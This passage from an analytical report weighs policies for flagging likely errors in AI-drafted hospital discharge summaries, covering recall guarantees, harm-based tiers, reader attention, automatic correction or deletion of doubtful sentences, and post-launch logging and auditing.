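A third policy is to guarantee recall. The designer decides how many errors may go unflagged and accepts however many flags that takes. The wording of the guarantee matters because a limit on the average share of missed errors can still allow misses in most documents. Bedi and colleagues limited only the average share of omissions that went unhighlighted. Their system met that limit in three collections of long documents, but it still left at least one important omission unhighlighted in 56 to 94 percent of documents. They suggest a strict limit where mistakes have serious consequences,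 as in medication plans at discharge, and a looser one where someone will check the source later.

A guarantee also holds only for documents like those used to set the threshold. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on short hospital admissions and applied it to long ones, 17.5 percent of the discharge summaries contained an unflagged error, above the 15 percent limit.

The larger weakness is that a flagged error counts as caught even if nobody reads the flag. Discharge summaries needed about eight flags each to meet the limit. If attention fell by 5 percent with each added flag, readers would give each of the eight about 70 percent of the attention that a single flag would get. A fall of 30 percent per flag, which is hard to believe for marks on one page, would leave about 8 percent. The guarantee would hold in either case.

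The fourth policy sorts statements into tiers by the harm they could do if wrong. The rule already accounts for harm, so the threshold for flagging an anticoagulant dose should be much lower than the threshold for the date of an old cataract operation. Suppose the sentence with an error probability of 0.05 in the earlier example gives an anticoagulant dose, and an error there would do ten times as much harm as an error in any of the others. Its expected harm is then 0.50, the highest of the five. Two flags are still best, but they should now mark this sentence and the one with an error probability of 0.40.

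Clinicians accepted a higher proportion of alerts at a hospital that ranked them than at one that did not, which is modest support for tiers. Using tiers also requires someone to judge how harmful each type of error would be. Bedi and colleagues note that their method could give more weight to severe errors, but they did not do this because their data included no clinically validated weights. Broad categories would be a practical start, with statements about doses, allergies and anticoagulants in the top tier. These categories would sometimes be wrong for individual patients, as severity levels for drug interactions are.

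| Policy | Flags in a clean summary | Flags in a poor summary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability cut-off | Few or none | Many | Needs accurate probabilities |
| Fixed number | Always the same | Always the same | Marks correct sentences in good summaries and misses errors in bad ones |
| Guaranteed recall | Depends on the detector | Often many | Counts ignored flags as successes |
| Tiers by harm | Few, if each tier has a cut-off | Mostly serious statements | Needs agreed estimates of harm |

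The policies can be combined. A cut-off that takes harm into account, with a maximum of two or three prominent flags, follows the derivation most closely and prevents a poor summary from having too many flags. If far more statements pass the cut-off than the maximum allows, it may be better to tell the reader that the whole draft is unreliable than to flag only two or three of them. A recall guarantee is still useful for comparing detectors before launch, because it shows how many flags each one needs to find the same share of errors.

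A hospital can also arrange the detectors themselves in tiers. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, written for the US Department of Defense, argues that systems with many false alarms can perform better together than any one of them alone. A second, more careful model could recheck each flagged sentence before the reader saw it. If it kept 90 percent of the correct flags and removed 80 percent of the false ones, precision for the better summarizer would rise from 13 to about 40 percent, while recall would fall from 86 to 77 percent. This assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they come from the same family.

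### The case against sparse flags

Showing fewer flags leaves more errors unmarked. In the five-sentence example, flagging two sentences leaves three unflagged, and those three together contain 0.17 errors per summary, or about one error in every six summaries. If a patient were harmed, a hospital that had known about doubts over the unflagged sentences and hidden them might find that hard to defend.

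False reassurance could leave more errors uncorrected than having no flags at all. In an invented example, many summaries contain 100 errors between them, and careful readers would correct 30 without flags. The hospital introduces flags that mark 20 of the errors, and readers correct 80 percent of those, or 16. But they now trust the unmarked text and correct only 10 percent of the other 80 errors, or eight. They correct 24 errors in all, six fewer than without flags. At these rates, the flags have to cover at least 29 percent of the errors before readers correct more than they would without them.

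Bedi and colleagues found no sign of such reliance. Clinicians with flags found 22.3 percent of the important omissions in places the system had not highlighted, and they edited unflagged errors about as often as flagged ones. But these three clinicians knew they were taking part in a test and had been told to search the source, which a physician at the end of a shift might not do. In laboratory experiments, people relied less on an aid that missed faults, but they could discover the misses, which a reader who never opens the chart cannot do.

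Adding flags is a poor way to catch missed errors if readers stop checking them. In the example, going from two flags to five covers 0.17 more errors on average but cuts the relative yield by more than half. That conclusion depends on the assumed loss of attention, so there is a fair case for more flags where attention turns out to be steady. The case is also stronger for some readers than for others. A clinician paid to review drafts full-time can work through eight flags per summary, while a physician looking for one fact before seeing a patient probably cannot.

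Designers could also have the summary show only the strongest flags, perhaps two, and let readers reveal the rest. Many readers would never do so, judging by the physicians in Montreal who rarely asked for a drug check when it did not appear automatically. A plain notice that the software has not verified the unmarked sentences would be easy to add, though people may soon stop seeing it if it never changes.

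Another option is to show how doubtful each sentence is. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier studies which found that people can make better decisions with a measure of risk than with only a single best guess, although they still fall short of the best possible results. Roulston and Smith also prefer that forecasters publish probabilities, so that each user can apply their own costs. The case is weaker for summaries, because confidence scores on language models' answers did not improve people's decisions in the study described in the previous section, and a busy reader may not want to decide what to do about a sentence marked "14 percent". Two or three shades of flag might be a workable compromise.

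The most promising reply is to have software correct doubtful statements before anyone reads them. It could compare each one with the cited note and rewrite it to match. In the clinic example, the sentence about the nurse explaining how to take the medications would be changed to say that the nurse would come in to see the patient. This takes none of the reader's attention. But the rewriting model can introduce new errors, and if it relies on the same detector as the flags, the errors that remain will be the ones that detector misses. Any flags shown afterwards should therefore come from a different detector, and the base rate of errors among the statements it checks will be lower.

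Removing the sentence is simpler and riskier, because it turns a false flag into an omission. A hospital course in the tests by Bedi and colleagues had 2.3 flags on average, at a precision of about 39 percent. Deleting every flagged sentence would remove about 0.9 unsupported statements and 1.4 supported ones. Deletion makes sense only if

error probability × harm of a wrong statement > (1 − error probability) × harm of a missing true one

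If leaving in a wrong statement is as harmful as deleting a true one, deletion is justified only when the error probability exceeds 50 percent, and none of the five sentences in the earlier example would qualify. If leaving in a wrong statement is four times as harmful, the threshold is 20 percent. Deleting a wrongly stated allergy may be safe if the allergy list appears elsewhere, but deleting a true one could be dangerous if the list does not.

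Withholding whole summaries discards even more correct text. With the same 15 percent limit, Bedi and colleagues had to reject 28 to 84 percent of the summaries. In one collection, the stricter of two rejection rules discarded 73 percent of the summaries that had no unsupported sentences.

### What to log after launch

Any number of flags chosen before launch is a guess, so the system should collect the data needed to correct it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of hospital software, advises managers to monitor several measures instead of relying on a single override rate. These are exposure, response time, reasons for overrides, effects on safety, how alerts are distributed across roles, and whether alerts call for any action. For flags, three sets of records would cover most of these measures.

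For each flag, the system should record when it was on the screen, whether the reader opened the linked source, and whether the reader then changed the sentence. It should also store the estimated error probability and the versions of the summarizer and detector. The share of flags that readers check is an estimate of the chance that they act on a flag. The share of checks that lead to a correction is roughly the precision that readers experience. These two shares can change independently.

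| Checks per flag | Corrections per check | Likely explanation | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Steady | Readers are busier or paying less attention | Show fewer flags or make checking easier |
| Steady | Fall | Flags have become less precise | Set the threshold again |
| Fall | Fall | Readers have noticed that flags are often wrong | Improve precision before adding flags |
| Fall | Rise | Readers check only the most doubtful sentences | Consider removing the weakest flags |

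These records are imperfect because a reader may open a source without reading it, or leave it unopened because they know from memory that the sentence is right. Physicians also rewrite sentences for style, so analysts should compare corrections of flagged sentences with edits to similar unflagged ones. They should also compare flags within the same range of error probability. Otherwise, a higher threshold would raise the average response simply because the remaining flags are more likely to mark real errors.

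For each reader, the system should count the flags seen in the past 90 days and how many of them a check showed to be false. Murad and colleagues used a 90-day count for reminders. Comparing each reader's later responses with their earlier ones would show whether response falls as exposure grows. If reviewers also judged whether the responses were correct, the first few months could serve as the baseline for the measure of alert fatigue that Ray and colleagues propose. Roulston and Smith point out that the best threshold changes over time if people react to recent false alarms, so a hospital might raise its threshold for a while after a run of false flags.

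Logs alone cannot show that the flags caused a decline, for the same reasons that cohort studies of alerts cannot. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning readers to a maximum of either two or five flags and comparing how often they correct real errors. The result would replace the borrowed 30 percent with a local figure. The trial would have to run for many months, since responses at UCLA took that long to fall.

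The hospital should measure errors in a random sample of unflagged statements, because without one it cannot estimate recall or detect false reassurance. Clinicians should compare the sampled statements with the chart without knowing which ones the system flagged, so some flagged statements have to be mixed in. Two clinicians should label each statement and settle their disagreements, because reviewers often differ on what counts as unsupported.

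With an error rate of 6.1 percent and a recall of 86 percent, about 1 percent of unflagged sentences are wrong. A sample of 300 of these sentences would contain about three errors, which is enough to notice a serious failure but not a small change. If 2 percent of the sample were wrong instead, recall would be about 75 percent. With the better summarizer, only about 0.23 percent of unflagged sentences would be wrong, and reviewers would have to read about 1,300 to find three errors. Sampling more heavily from statements about doses, allergies and anticoagulants would make better use of their time, as long as the analysts correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall error rate.
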